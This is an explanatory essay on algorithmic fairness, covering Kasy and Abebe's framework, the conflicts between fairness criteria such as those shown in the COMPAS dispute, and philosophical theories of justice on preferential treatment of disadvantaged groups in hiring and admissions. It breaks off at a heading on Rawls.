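# Whether justice can require favouring a disadvantaged group in automated decisions

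## Equal treatment and equal outcomes in automated decisions

Employers, universities, banks and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to hire, admit, lend to or release from jail. Research on algorithmic fairness draws on computer science, economics, law and philosophy to study when such systems treat people fairly. Most proposed definitions of fairness compare two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and require in some form that people of equal merit get equal treatment. Critics doubt that this is enough when the groups start out unequal.

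The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) illustrates the doubt with two hypothetical cases in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*. In one, a company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will add most to its profits, so that it can promote them. It passes over several Black employees, including Lakisha and Jamal, and promotes their white colleagues Emily and Greg. An audit traces the difference to care duties. From historical data, the algorithm predicted that Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal to look after elderly relatives, which might leave them less available outside regular hours. An economist who testifies about the system finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximises profit, as the company intended.

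The other case concerns a university that admits undergraduates by their predicted grades, which it estimates from school grades, standardised tests and demographic information. Minority students have long been under-represented there, and the university partly corrects for this by admitting them at a lower predicted grade than other applicants. It rejects John, who is white, and he complains. An auditor concludes that the system discriminated because it did not treat applicants with the same predicted grade equally.

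Both verdicts depend on whether people with the same predicted merit got the same decision. The company passes this test and the university fails it. The test allows a decision-maker to use any feature that really does predict merit. The economist would therefore reach the same verdict on the company even if its predictions about Lakisha and Jamal were accurate, rather than crude stereotypes, and a better model would not have promoted them either. The test does not cover what happens to the people concerned, including the income and status that Lakisha and Jamal lose and the careers that open up to the students whom the university admits.

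### From features to outcomes

In these systems, the decision-maker collects features of each candidate, such as grades, work history or age. A statistical model fitted to past cases with known results uses those features to predict the candidate's merit. The decision-maker sets a cut-off and gives the favourable decision, the one the candidate wants, to everyone whose predicted merit is above it. In Kasy's notation, the features are X, merit is M, and the prediction is m(X) = E[M | X], the average merit of people with features X. An employer who pays a wage w and cares only about profit hires exactly the candidates for whom m(X) is greater than w, because each is expected to bring in more than they cost. A university with a fixed number of places sets the cut-off at the level that fills them.

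"Merit" is a technical word here. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use it for whatever the decision-maker cares about and tries to predict: a worker's productivity, a student's later success, a defendant's reoffending. It does not imply that anyone deserves anything. They keep the word "outcome" for what the person on the receiving end cares about, such as income or days in jail. (Much of the technical literature calls M the outcome, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

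Suppose a candidate applies for a sales job that pays $40,000 a year. Her merit is the revenue she would bring in, say $45,000. The decision is whether the firm hires her. Her outcome is her income over the following year, which is $40,000 if she gets the job and otherwise depends on what else she can find. If she has good contacts and another offer at $35,000, a rejection costs her $5,000. If the best she can find pays $15,000, it costs her $25,000. Her merit and the firm's decision are the same in both cases, so a measure based only on those two cannot capture the difference.

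### Three criteria of fairness

Suppose that 40 people from an advantaged group and 40 from a disadvantaged group apply to a firm with 30 posts. Of these, 24 advantaged and 20 disadvantaged applicants would do the job well. The firm cannot directly observe who they are, but it has a test. In both groups, 80% of the people who score high would do well, as would 40% of those who score low. Twenty advantaged and ten disadvantaged applicants score high, and the firm hires those thirty.

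| | Capable, hired | Capable, rejected | Unsuited, hired | Unsuited, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Disadvantaged group | 8 | 12 | 2 | 18 |

Predictive parity holds when, among people who receive the same decision, average merit is the same in each group. The firm meets this standard. In both groups, 80% of the people it hires do well (16 out of 20 in the advantaged group and 8 out of 10 in the disadvantaged group), and 40% of the people it rejects would have done well. Economists have long used a version of this criterion to look for prejudice. If police searches find drugs more often in white drivers' cars than in Black drivers' cars, that suggests police have been searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

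A different standard, equal error rates, requires that people of the same merit face the same chance of a wrong decision, whatever their group. The firm does badly by this standard. It turns away 8 of the 24 capable people in the advantaged group (33%) but 12 of the 20 in the disadvantaged group (60%). It also hires 25% of the unsuited people in the advantaged group and only 10% of those in the disadvantaged group, so both kinds of error favour the advantaged group. A firm with 42 posts and a different test might hire 18 of the 24 capable advantaged applicants and 15 of the 20 capable disadvantaged ones, along with 4 of the 16 unsuited advantaged applicants and 5 of the 20 unsuited disadvantaged ones. Every error rate would then be 25%. But predictive parity would be lost, since 82% of the advantaged hires would do well, compared with 75% of the disadvantaged hires.

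Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, regardless of merit. The original firm hires half of the advantaged applicants and a quarter of the disadvantaged ones. To equalise the rates with the same 30 posts, it would have to hire 15 from each group, replacing five high scorers from the advantaged group with five low scorers from the disadvantaged group. On average, 12 of the 15 advantaged hires and 10 of the 15 disadvantaged hires would then do well.

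Predictive parity requires two groups to have the same ratio of capable to unsuited people, both among the hired and among the rejected. Equal error rates require them to have the same ratio of hired to rejected people, both among the capable and among the unsuited. When prediction is imperfect, these ratios together determine all four shares in a row of the table, so two groups that satisfy both criteria must have the same proportion of capable people.

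Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result of this kind for risk scores in general. They also showed that coming close to meeting all the conditions at once requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal groups, and that it makes no difference whether a machine or a human being assigns the scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the conflict through one equation:

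FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the hiring example, p is the share of people in a group who are capable, PPV the share of hires who do well, FPR the share of unsuited people who are hired, and FNR the share of capable people who are not hired. They are related by the formula FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). The FPR is therefore 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.67, or 25%, for the advantaged group and 1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, for the disadvantaged group. Predictive parity makes the middle factor the same for both groups, but the first factor still differs because p differs. So as long as some hires fail, the groups must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

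These papers grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, many US states and localities use it to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and race is not among its inputs. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was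 equally predictive for both groups. The same data roughly supported this, since 63% of the Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones. ProPublica answered that the score looks different to a defendant whom it wrongly marks as a future criminal. Both sides' figures were broadly right. Because recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, a score that was equally predictive for both groups could not also have had equal error rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error had inflated the reoffending figures, giving 45.1% overall instead of 36.2%, but correcting it hardly changes the error rates.

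The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "like cases" can mean people with the same score, which favours Northpointe, or people who go on to behave the same way, which favours its critics.

### Preferential treatment and distributive justice

The effect of a wrong score depends on what officials do with it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra length multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score meant 100 more days in jail, then on the Broward figures Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend over 20 days longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a high score led to a support programme instead,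 the same errors would benefit them.

That shifts attention from decisions to outcomes, and to the between-group gap, the difference between two groups' average outcomes. The firm with 30 posts illustrates this gap if it pays $30,000 and the applicants it rejects find other work, at $20,000 for advantaged applicants and $16,000 for disadvantaged ones. When the firm hires by test score alone, the two groups earn $25,000 and $19,500 on average, a gap of $5,500. When it hires 15 from each group, the averages are $23,750 and $21,250, and the gap shrinks to $2,500. A gap remains because disadvantaged applicants still earn less than advantaged ones when rejected. Kasy also shows algebraically that when one group starts out worse off for other reasons, equal rates of favourable decisions leave a gap, and only a higher rate for that group would remove it.

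Preferential treatment is a decision rule that gives members of a disadvantaged group favourable decisions at a lower level of predicted merit than others. Hiring 15 from each group is one example, and the university's lower cut-off is another. Demographic parity does not always involve preferential treatment, because one cut-off would produce equal hiring rates if both groups had the same spread of test scores. A rule can also be preferential in effect while aiming at some other kind of equality. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Among defendants marked as higher risk under the revised scheme, 69% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. In effect, it took a higher predicted risk to flag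 a Black defendant. To get equal outcomes, Chouldechova told the reporters, "You would have to treat people differently."

Imposing a formal fairness criterion does not reliably help the worse-off group either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that in college admissions, the popular formal criteria can give a university a student body that is both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had by designing its policy around the results it wanted. A university that cares about who graduates may therefore have to choose its admission cut-offs with that in mind and justify them by something other than a fairness statistic.

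Those grounds would have to come from distributive justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens are shared across a society. Kasy and Abebe object to equal treatment as the standard partly on such grounds, since unequal treatment can offset inequalities that existed before anyone applied. But justice requires a rule that narrows the gap only if the gap is unjust and closing it is this university's responsibility, rather than that of, say, the tax system or the schools. John's complaint also needs an answer, and whether there is a good one depends on what makes discrimination wrong.

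Can justice require a university to lower its cut-off for a disadvantaged group, or does it at most permit this? On a common view, equal treatment is the norm, and a university may depart from it only if the purpose is good enough and the departure is modest. A university that kept a single cut-off for everyone would then have done nothing wrong. On a more demanding view, the single cut-off would itself be unjust, at least where there was no weightier reason against lowering it, and the applicants it excluded would have grounds for complaint.

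## Kasy and Abebe's argument against equal treatment as the standard

The more demanding view needs a reason to reject equal treatment as the standard, and Kasy and Abebe offer one. They argue that a decision rule can treat people of equal merit alike and still leave a society more unequal than a rule that does not. Much of their paper, which they presented at a computer science conference in 2021, is mathematical. They separate the decision-maker's success, the fairness of the decisions and the inequality of the results, and work out how a single change of rule affects each.

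### Profit, fairness and inequality as separate quantities

Write W = 1 for a favourable decision and W = 0 for an unfavourable one, and let c be the cost of each favourable decision. The decision-maker wants to maximise

μ = E[W(M − c)],

where E stands for the average over all candidates. For an employer, c is the wage and μ is profit per applicant. A university with a fixed number of places pays no wage, but each place it fills is one it cannot give to somebody else. There, c stands for the merit of the best candidate it has to turn away.

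To measure fairness, Kasy and Abebe take the difference in average merit between the members of two groups who get the favourable decision:

π = E[M | W = 1, A = 1] − E[M | W = 1, A = 0].

Here A = 1 marks the disadvantaged group. The firm with 30 posts had π = 0, since 80% of its hires from each group did well. If π is negative, a firm's disadvantaged hires are less productive on average than its other hires, and an economist would suspect that it has set them a lower bar. (A matching measure covers the people whom the firm rejects.)

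The remaining quantity, ν, describes how outcomes are spread over a population. Each person has one outcome, Y¹, if the decision is favourable and another, Y⁰, if it is not. For the sales applicant with poor contacts, these were $40,000 and $15,000. Kasy and Abebe leave the choice of ν open, so it could be the variance of income, the between-group gap, or a measure of social welfare such as the average of Y^γ, with γ below 1. If γ is 1/2, a rise in someone's income from 1 to 4 increases their Y^γ by 1, while a rise from 100 to 103 increases it by only about 0.15, so gains to the poor count for more. The population can also include people who never applied, whom μ and π both leave out.

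### Why a successful profit-maximiser counts as fair

According to the paper's Observation 1, a firm satisfies predictive parity if it predicts merit perfectly and maximises μ without constraints, and if merit and the decision each take only the values 0 and 1. With c between 0 and 1, the firm hires everyone with M = 1 and nobody with M = 0, so average merit among its hires is 1 in both groups and π is 0. This holds however few members of the disadvantaged group have M = 1, and whatever the reason. Kasy (2026), in the lecture slides *Fairness and machine learning*, calls such a firm's decisions "fair by assumption".

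The result depends on all of its conditions. If merit came in degrees, a firm that hired everyone worth more than the wage could hire people whose merit averages 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other, even though it applied the same threshold to both. Imperfect prediction can have a similar effect, as an example in Kasy's 2024 review shows. Half of each group is productive, half holds, say, a certificate, and the wage is half of what a productive worker brings in. In one group every certificate holder is productive, and in the other three quarters are. The firm does best by hiring all the certificate holders. π is then 1/4, although the firm did not act on prejudice.

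A firm can therefore fail the test in three ways: by indulging a prejudice at the expense of profit, by measuring merit badly, or by predicting it imperfectly. In each case it earns less than it would with perfect knowledge and no prejudice. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1957 defined discrimination by employers as a departure from profit maximisation. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, calls the framework "implicitly libertarian" because it accepts whatever profit-maximising firms decide in a competitive market, regardless of the consequences for anyone's welfare.

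A defender of predictive parity can accept all of this, because the criterion is a test for discrimination and need not also detect poverty or bad schools. Observation 1 limits what an audit that finds no discrimination can prove, though it does not refute this defence. The economist in the promotion case could truthfully report that the company had not discriminated, without settling whether it owed Lakisha and Jamal anything more.

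Real firms do not know everything, so Kasy's 2024 review extends the result to firms that come close. Let R be the profit per applicant that a firm forgoes by comparison with one that knows everybody's merit. If a productive worker brings in 1 and an unproductive one nothing,

R = (1 − c) × (share of applicants who are productive but rejected) + c × (share who are unproductive but hired).

Kasy proves that, among applicants of the same merit, the two groups' hiring rates can differ by at most

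R / min(c, 1 − c) × (1/P₁ + 1/P₀),

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all applicants who have that merit and belong to the disadvantaged and the advantaged group. A parallel formula limits the differences in average merit among the people hired and among the people rejected. The reasoning is simple. The fairness criteria require the groups to have equal error rates, and a firm that maximises profit tries to make all its error rates small. If they are all near zero, they are also near each other. On this view, the conflict between fairness criteria that Kleinberg and Chouldechova proved fades as profits approach their maximum.

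Suppose two groups are the same size, half the people in each are productive, and the wage is 0.5. If the firm gets 1% of its decisions wrong, R is 0.005, and the two groups' hiring rates for equally productive people differ by at most 8 percentage points. But the maximum here is the profit of a firm that knows how productive every applicant is, which may be far more than a real firm can earn with the information it has. Suppose that at the firm with 30 posts a capable worker brings in $60,000, an unsuited one brings in nothing, and the wage is $30,000. The firm then maximises its expected profit by hiring exactly the 30 high scorers, but it still misjudges 26 of the 80 applicants. For capable applicants, the formula's limit on the difference in hiring rates between the groups is more than 200 percentage points, although the difference cannot exceed 100. Maximising profit therefore guarantees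 near-fairness in this sense only where prediction is very good.

### Three limits of fairness criteria

Kasy and Abebe's first objection is that criteria based on merit legitimise any inequality that merit explains. Their example is an employer whose predictions improve. At first, the employer can see only which group each applicant belongs to. Average merit in both groups exceeds the wage, so it hires everyone. This violates predictive parity, because one group's hires are less productive on average. A better algorithm then reveals each person's merit, and the employer hires only the productive applicants. The difference in average merit between the two groups' hires, π, is now zero, but some people have no job. If the groups are of equal size and 80% of the advantaged and 60% of the disadvantaged are productive, everyone starts with an outcome of 1, meaning a job. Afterwards 30% of people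 have an outcome of 0, the variance of outcomes has risen from 0 to 0.21, and the gap between the groups' average outcomes has risen from 0 to 0.2.

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) studies what better prediction does when resources are scarce. In its model, a score mixes a person's true level of risk with random noise, two groups differ by Δ in their average risk, and only people who score above a high cut-off t receive the resource. The ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t·ρ·Δ), where ρ is the accuracy of the score, from 0 to 1. This happens because noise lifts some members of the lower-scoring group over the cut-off, and a more accurate score has less noise. In the paper's simulation, the groups average 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1. With those figures and places for the top 1%, members of the higher-scoring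 group are about 1.3 times as likely to be selected when ρ is 0.2, and about 3.9 times as likely when ρ is 1.

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in risk scores for 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and for about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. But they varied accuracy by adding noise to existing scores, so that part of the finding was almost guaranteed. The pattern also does not always harm the worse-off group. Black patients in the cancer data had a higher predicted risk of death than white patients, so if the resource is extra care, a more accurate ranking gives them a larger share.

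The second objection is that the criteria are "narrowly bracketed" because they cover how one algorithm treats people and leave out the inequalities that people bring with them. Demographic parity has this limit too. Kasy gives an example in which equal hiring rates leave a gap. Members of the disadvantaged group have a handicap of 1, equal to the value of being hired, so that Y = W − A. If the employer hires both groups at the same rate r, their average outcomes are r and r − 1, and the gap is 1 whatever r is. To make the averages equal, the employer would have to hire every member of the disadvantaged group and nobody else. A smaller handicap would need a smaller difference in hiring rates, and no hiring rule could offset a handicap larger than the value of the job.

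Kasy and Abebe's third objection is that the criteria compare groups and ignore inequality within them. They connect this with intersectional criticism, which concerns people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and give a case where requiring predictive parity increases overall inequality. The objection is also a problem for preferential treatment, since a lower cut-off for a group also sorts people by group.

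Kasy's slides put equal error rates in the same class as predictive parity, but list demographic parity and individual fairness as having only some of these limits. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for people with similar features, whatever their group, so it does not depend on group categories. However, it does not restrict how differently a firm may treat people whose features differ.

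### One change of rule, three effects

Proposition 1 puts the conflict in general form. Start from a rule under which a person with features x gets the favourable decision with probability w*(x), and change that probability slightly, by ε·dw(x). Per unit of ε, the three quantities change by

dμ = E[l(X) · dw(X)]

dπ = E[p(X) · dw(X)]

dν = E[n(X) · dw(X)].

Each effect is the change of rule multiplied by a weight and averaged over people, and the weights differ:

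- l(x) = m(x) − c is the expected profit on a person with features x.
- p(x) is the effect on the fairness measure. For a disadvantaged candidate, it is the difference between m(x) and the average merit of that group's hires, divided by the proportion of all applicants who are hires from that group. For an advantaged candidate, it is the corresponding expression with a minus sign.
- n(x) is the effect on inequality or welfare of moving such people from Y⁰ to Y¹. It equals, on average, their gain Y¹ − Y⁰ multiplied by a welfare weight, which is how much ν counts a small gain to a given person.

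If ν is average income, the welfare weight is 1 for everybody. If ν is the variance, the weight is about 2(Y − E[Y]), so the variance falls when someone below the average gains a little and rises when someone above it does.

Suppose the firm with 30 posts creates one more and gives it to a low scorer from the disadvantaged group. She has a 40% chance of doing well, so the firm can expect $24,000 in revenue for a wage of $30,000, a loss of $6,000. The average merit of its disadvantaged hires falls from 80% to about 76%, which breaks predictive parity. Her income rises from $16,000 to $30,000, which adds $350 to her group's average and narrows the between-group gap from $5,500 to $5,150. Hiring a low scorer from the advantaged group instead would also cost the firm $6,000 and would break parity in the opposite direction, but it would widen the gap by $250.

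Hiring her therefore reduces profit and fairness as π measures it, but makes the groups more equal. It also slightly increases the variance of income among the 80 applicants, because $30,000 is further above their average of $22,250 than $16,000 is below it. So whether the hire reduces inequality depends on the choice of ν. More generally, Kasy and Abebe note that conflicts can arise whenever l, p and n are not rescaled and shifted versions of one another.

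The proposition also implies that a firm that must keep π at zero does best to hire when l(x) is greater than λp(x), where the constant λ sets the penalty for disturbing parity. In one of the groups, a more productive candidate brings a higher profit but also a larger penalty. If λ is large enough, the penalty rises faster than the profit, with the odd result that the firm does best to hire the weaker candidates from that group and reject the stronger ones. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, found such rules in a broader setting. They characterised the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's utility and many measures of group fairness, including some based on how decisions affect people and some that give priority to the worst-off group. The best rules set cut-offs separately for each group, and under some measures they select people below a cut-off instead of above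 it.

An auditor can use the proposition to estimate how replacing one algorithm with another would change ν. The change is roughly the average of the change in w(x) multiplied by n(x), scaled by the share of the population whom the algorithm handles. An algorithm that covers 1% of a country's residents will therefore usually have a small effect on national inequality. The auditor must first choose the outcome, the measure and the population, which Kasy and Abebe describe as normative choices. The method assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. Kasy and Abebe apply it to the COMPAS data, and also run the analysis in reverse to infer whose welfare an existing rule implicitly favours.

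### The abolished hiring subsidy

The example in the paper that comes closest to preferential treatment is a hiring subsidy. The two groups of applicants are the same size, half of each group is productive, and the employer can tell who is productive. The wage is between 0 and 1, and the employer receives a subsidy of 1 for each member of the disadvantaged group it hires, so it hires everyone except the unproductive members of the advantaged group. After a reform abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people. Each person's outcome is (1 − A) + W, so members of the advantaged group start 1 ahead, and a job adds 1 for anyone.

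| Type of applicant (a quarter of the total each) | Outcome with the subsidy | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

Abolishing the subsidy restores predictive parity. With the subsidy, all of the advantaged hires are productive but only half of the disadvantaged ones are; without it, every hire is productive. But abolition also raises the variance of outcomes from 3/16 to 1/2 and widens the gap between the groups from 1/2 to 1. Average welfare, measured by the square root of each outcome, falls from 1.10 to 0.85.

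Only the last row of the table changes. When the subsidy is abolished, the unproductive members of the disadvantaged group lose their jobs and no other applicant gains anything, because the employer now hires half of all applicants instead of three quarters. The subsidy costs 1/2 per applicant, and the people who pay for it are not included in the distribution of outcomes. The example thus compares a labour market that has extra jobs, paid for by other people, with one that does not. A university with a fixed number of places faces a harder choice, since it can admit one more applicant only by turning away another.

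A variant of the example, calculated for this report and not taken from Kasy and Abebe, holds hiring at half of all applicants to show what preferential treatment does without extra jobs. There are 800 applicants, 400 from each group. An employer that selects purely by merit hires the 200 productive people in each group. Under a preferential rule, it hires three quarters of the disadvantaged group and one quarter of the advantaged group, taking productive people first. That gives 300 disadvantaged hires, of whom 200 are productive, and 100 advantaged hires, all productive. In the table below, output is the average merit the employer obtains per applicant, before wages.

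| Rule | Share hired | Variance of outcomes | Between-group gap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Merit alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Preferential rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Disadvantaged applicants only | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Even with no extra jobs, the preferential rule halves both the variance and the gap. It lowers the employer's output by 1/8 per applicant, or a quarter. At a wage of 0.5, this halves its profit. To close the gap completely, the employer would have to hire all 400 disadvantaged applicants and nobody else, which would leave it with no profit at the same wage.

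Some applicants also lose out in this version. A hundred productive people from the advantaged group miss out on jobs they would have had under selection by merit, and a hundred unproductive people from the disadvantaged group get those jobs. The outcome for each person who loses a job falls from 2 to 1, and the outcome for each person who gains one rises from 0 to 1. Overall inequality falls because everyone who loses a job has the head start. If the head start were δ instead of 1, each such exchange would leave average outcomes unchanged and reduce the sum of their squares by 2δ. Displacing an advantaged applicant who had no head start would not reduce the variance.

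### From reducing inequality to a requirement of justice

Kasy and Abebe do not claim that anyone must adopt preferential treatment, and their argument does not imply it. They write that unequal treatment that compensates for existing inequalities "might reduce overall inequality", and they recommend a focus on inequality for settings where "we presume that inequalities of social outcomes are socially created" and presume the same of merit. Kasy takes a firmer position in the 2024 review, which urges researchers to stop asking whether profit justifies unequal treatment and to study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare, though it allows for a mixed standard that also gives some weight to profits. Kasy's 2025 book *The Means of Prediction* discusses control over the objectives of AI systems. According to a review by the economist David Autor (2026), Kasy wants to redistribute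 that control through democratic governance. Even so, a way of evaluating decision rules does not by itself oblige anyone to adopt the rule that comes out best.

The stronger conclusion needs more premises. A reconstruction, which goes beyond anything in the paper, might run as follows:

1. The justice of a decision rule depends on its effect on the distribution of outcomes.
2. The existing inequality between the groups is unjust, and differences in merit partly result from it.
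3. Preferential treatment would reduce that inequality.
4. The decision-maker or its regulator owes that reduction, by this means.
5. Nobody whom the rule turns down has a stronger claim against it.

If all five hold, justice requires preferential treatment in the case at hand.

Kasy's welfare framework includes something close to premise 1, since policies are judged by how well off they leave each individual. Kasy acknowledges that this excludes libertarian views, on which outcomes are just if they result from private property, contracts and voluntary exchange. A libertarian could accept Proposition 1 and still deny that ν bears on justice. Premise 1 does not imply that only outcomes matter, so whether the people turned down have a complaint is a separate question.

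Premise 2 makes two claims, and the argument needs both. If the gap between the groups were not unjust, a preferential rule would have no injustice to correct. The claim about merit answers an employer who says it hired the more productive people. Even if the prediction that Lakisha would be less available in the evenings was accurate, her care duties may be part of an unjust division of work, in which case the company is using one effect of the injustice to justify another. Kasy and Abebe presume that such explanations hold in the settings they have in mind, but someone would have to show this for each group and measure of merit.

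Premise 3 is true in the subsidy example because the example assumes that the head start is fixed, the job is worth the same to everyone, applicants do not study more or less in response to the rule, and other employers do not react. None of these assumptions is guaranteed in a real labour market, so the premise needs evidence about actual policies.

The burden of premise 4 falls on different people in the two versions of the example. Under the subsidy, someone outside the firm pays, and the employer simply acts in its own interest. When the number of jobs is fixed, the employer gives up a quarter of its output and a hundred applicants lose jobs they would have had. Someone who thinks the gap is unjust could therefore support the subsidy, or tax-funded cash transfers, and still deny that the employer owes anything. Without premise 4, the argument would show at most that favouring the disadvantaged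 group is permissible.

Premise 5 holds easily for the original subsidy, which takes no job away from anyone. It is harder to defend when places are limited, because a hundred applicants are then in the same position as John, whom the university rejected. They can point out that they would have done the job better than the people who got it, and that they did not create the inequality. They may have a complaint, but premise 5 requires only that it be no stronger than the case for the rule.

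Premises 1 to 4 support at most a pro tanto requirement, one that has weight but that other considerations can outweigh. Premise 5 deals with the complaints of rejected applicants, but other people may have objections too. When a hospital hires surgeons, for example, patients suffer much of the harm from any loss of skill, but the comparison between applicants does not include them.

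## Which theories of justice could make preferential treatment a requirement

A university that sets a lower cut-off for minority applicants might claim only that the rule is permissible, so it is free to adopt the rule or not. It might also claim that the rule is good policy, for example because it leads to more doctors in districts that lack them. But a policy that does good can still be unjust, and rejecting a good policy may be unwise without being unjust to anyone. A pro tanto requirement means that justice itself counts in favour of the rule, even if other reasons outweigh it, just as a promise still counts for something when an emergency excuses someone from keeping it. The strongest claim is that justice requires the rule all things considered, after every competing reason has been weighed.

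The two stronger claims need an account of justice. In the reconstructed argument, that account is premise 1, which is that the justice of a rule depends on the distribution of outcomes. Premise 2 is that the gap between the groups is unjust. Theories of justice differ on both premises.

### Nagel's defence without a requirement

The law school that turned down Marco DeFunis in the early 1970s is a real counterpart to Kasy's university. It ranked most applicants by a predicted average. According to The New York Review of Books, a special committee considered minority applicants separately, and most of those the school accepted had predicted averages below the general cut-off. The school conceded that it would certainly have accepted a minority applicant with DeFunis's average.

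While that case was in the courts, the philosopher Thomas Nagel published an influential defence of such rules, *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973). In his account, a society comes to consider them in stages. It first abolishes deliberate barriers against Black people and women. It then notices that people also discriminate unconsciously, and asks selectors to make a deliberate effort to be impartial. But impartial selectors still reward the better prepared, so the society funds remedial training. If training fails to overcome some unjustly caused disadvantages, the society must either let them affect who gets desirable positions or adopt "a system of compensatory discrimination" (Nagel, quoted in Taylor 2009, *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*).

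Nagel concludes that justice does not require preferential policies, but that they are not seriously unjust either. In *The Policy of Preference*, the 1979 version of his argument, he reasons that the system they depart from is already unjust, quite apart from racial or sexual discrimination. It distributes pay and esteem according to demand, and the abilities most in demand depend heavily on natural gifts, which nobody earns. A white candidate who loses a place to someone less qualified therefore loses an advantage that the system had no just basis for attaching to better qualifications.

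The same diagnosis helps explain why Nagel does not think justice requires preferential treatment. A lower cut-off changes who gets the highly rewarded positions but leaves the rewards as unequal as before. Even if racial and sexual injustice shrank, clever people would still be paid far more than others. Nagel does see good policy reasons for preferences, which Taylor reports include raising the income and status of oppressed groups and training more Black physicians, who are more likely than others to work in inner-city districts with desperate needs.

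The injustice of a system cannot by itself excuse every departure from it, since a bribe is also a departure. A preferential rule has a better excuse because it offsets some of the unjustly caused disadvantages, so justice seems to count in its favour, at least a little. Nagel's premises fit the view that justice does not require preferential treatment all things considered better than they fit the view that there is not even a pro tanto requirement, which other considerations could outweigh.

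### Equality, priority and luck

Suppose the university has one place left. John would later earn $60,000 a year with the place and $40,000 without it. Carmen, a minority applicant with a lower predicted grade, would earn $40,000 with it and $25,000 without it. The place would raise John's earnings by $20,000 a year and Carmen's by $15,000.

Someone who thinks that justice consists in equal outcomes would give the place to Carmen, because the two would then earn the same, whereas admitting John would leave them $35,000 apart. This theory supports premise 1 directly. As in Kasy's hiring example, it could also require far more than a modestly lower cut-off. The theory counts a loss to John as an improvement even when Carmen gains nothing. Because of this levelling-down objection, most egalitarians treat equality as one value among several, in which case it yields a pro tanto requirement.

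Others hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not they reduce inequality. Parfit, who made this distinction prominent, discusses an example from Nagel. A parent of two children can move to a city, where one child, who has a painful disability, could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the other, who is healthy, would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, even though the benefit is smaller, but allows that other considerations can outweigh this urgency.

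The university's case also depends on how much weight urgency gets. Kasy and Abebe's measure adds up Y^γ over people, where Y is income in thousands of dollars. With γ = 1/2, admitting John scores higher than admitting Carmen (12.75 to 12.65). With γ = 1/4, which gives more weight to the poor, admitting Carmen scores higher (5.03 to 5.02). A priority view may therefore require the lower cut-off or reject it, depending on how much each applicant would gain and how steeply the weights fall as income rises.

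The priority view also gives no weight to group membership itself. Carmen has a stronger claim because she would otherwise earn $25,000, and a white applicant with the same prospects would have an equally strong one. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, adds that giving priority to the worst off need not support changing the selection rule. An employer might do more for them by hiring strictly on merit and giving them the money it saved, since the very worst off rarely have the borderline qualifications that a more lenient rule rewards.

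Luck egalitarians regard an inequality as unjust if it results from circumstances that people did not choose, such as their parents or the schools near their home, and as acceptable if it results from choices for which they are responsible. This view strongly supports premise 2, because it is enough that Carmen did not choose her school, and nobody has to prove that anyone behaved wrongly.

The economist John Roemer has proposed applying the idea by sorting people into types according to their circumstances and comparing each person with others of the same type. If one student's predicted grade of 62 is better than 90% of those in her type, and another student's 74 is better than 90% of those in his, the theory treats the two as having made equal use of their chances. A university that followed the proposal would set a separate cut-off for each type, and there could be many more than two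 types. Race would affect the cut-offs only where it shaped people's circumstances, so the children of rich minority families might face the same cut-off as other rich children.

One difficulty for luck egalitarianism is deciding what people have chosen. Lakisha, whom the company in Kasy's other example did not promote, may have decided to have children. If she is responsible for the consequences, her lost promotion is not an injustice under this theory. In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected, among other things, that luck egalitarianism leaves people who care for dependants unprotected against such losses.

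### Rawls and the problem of bonus points

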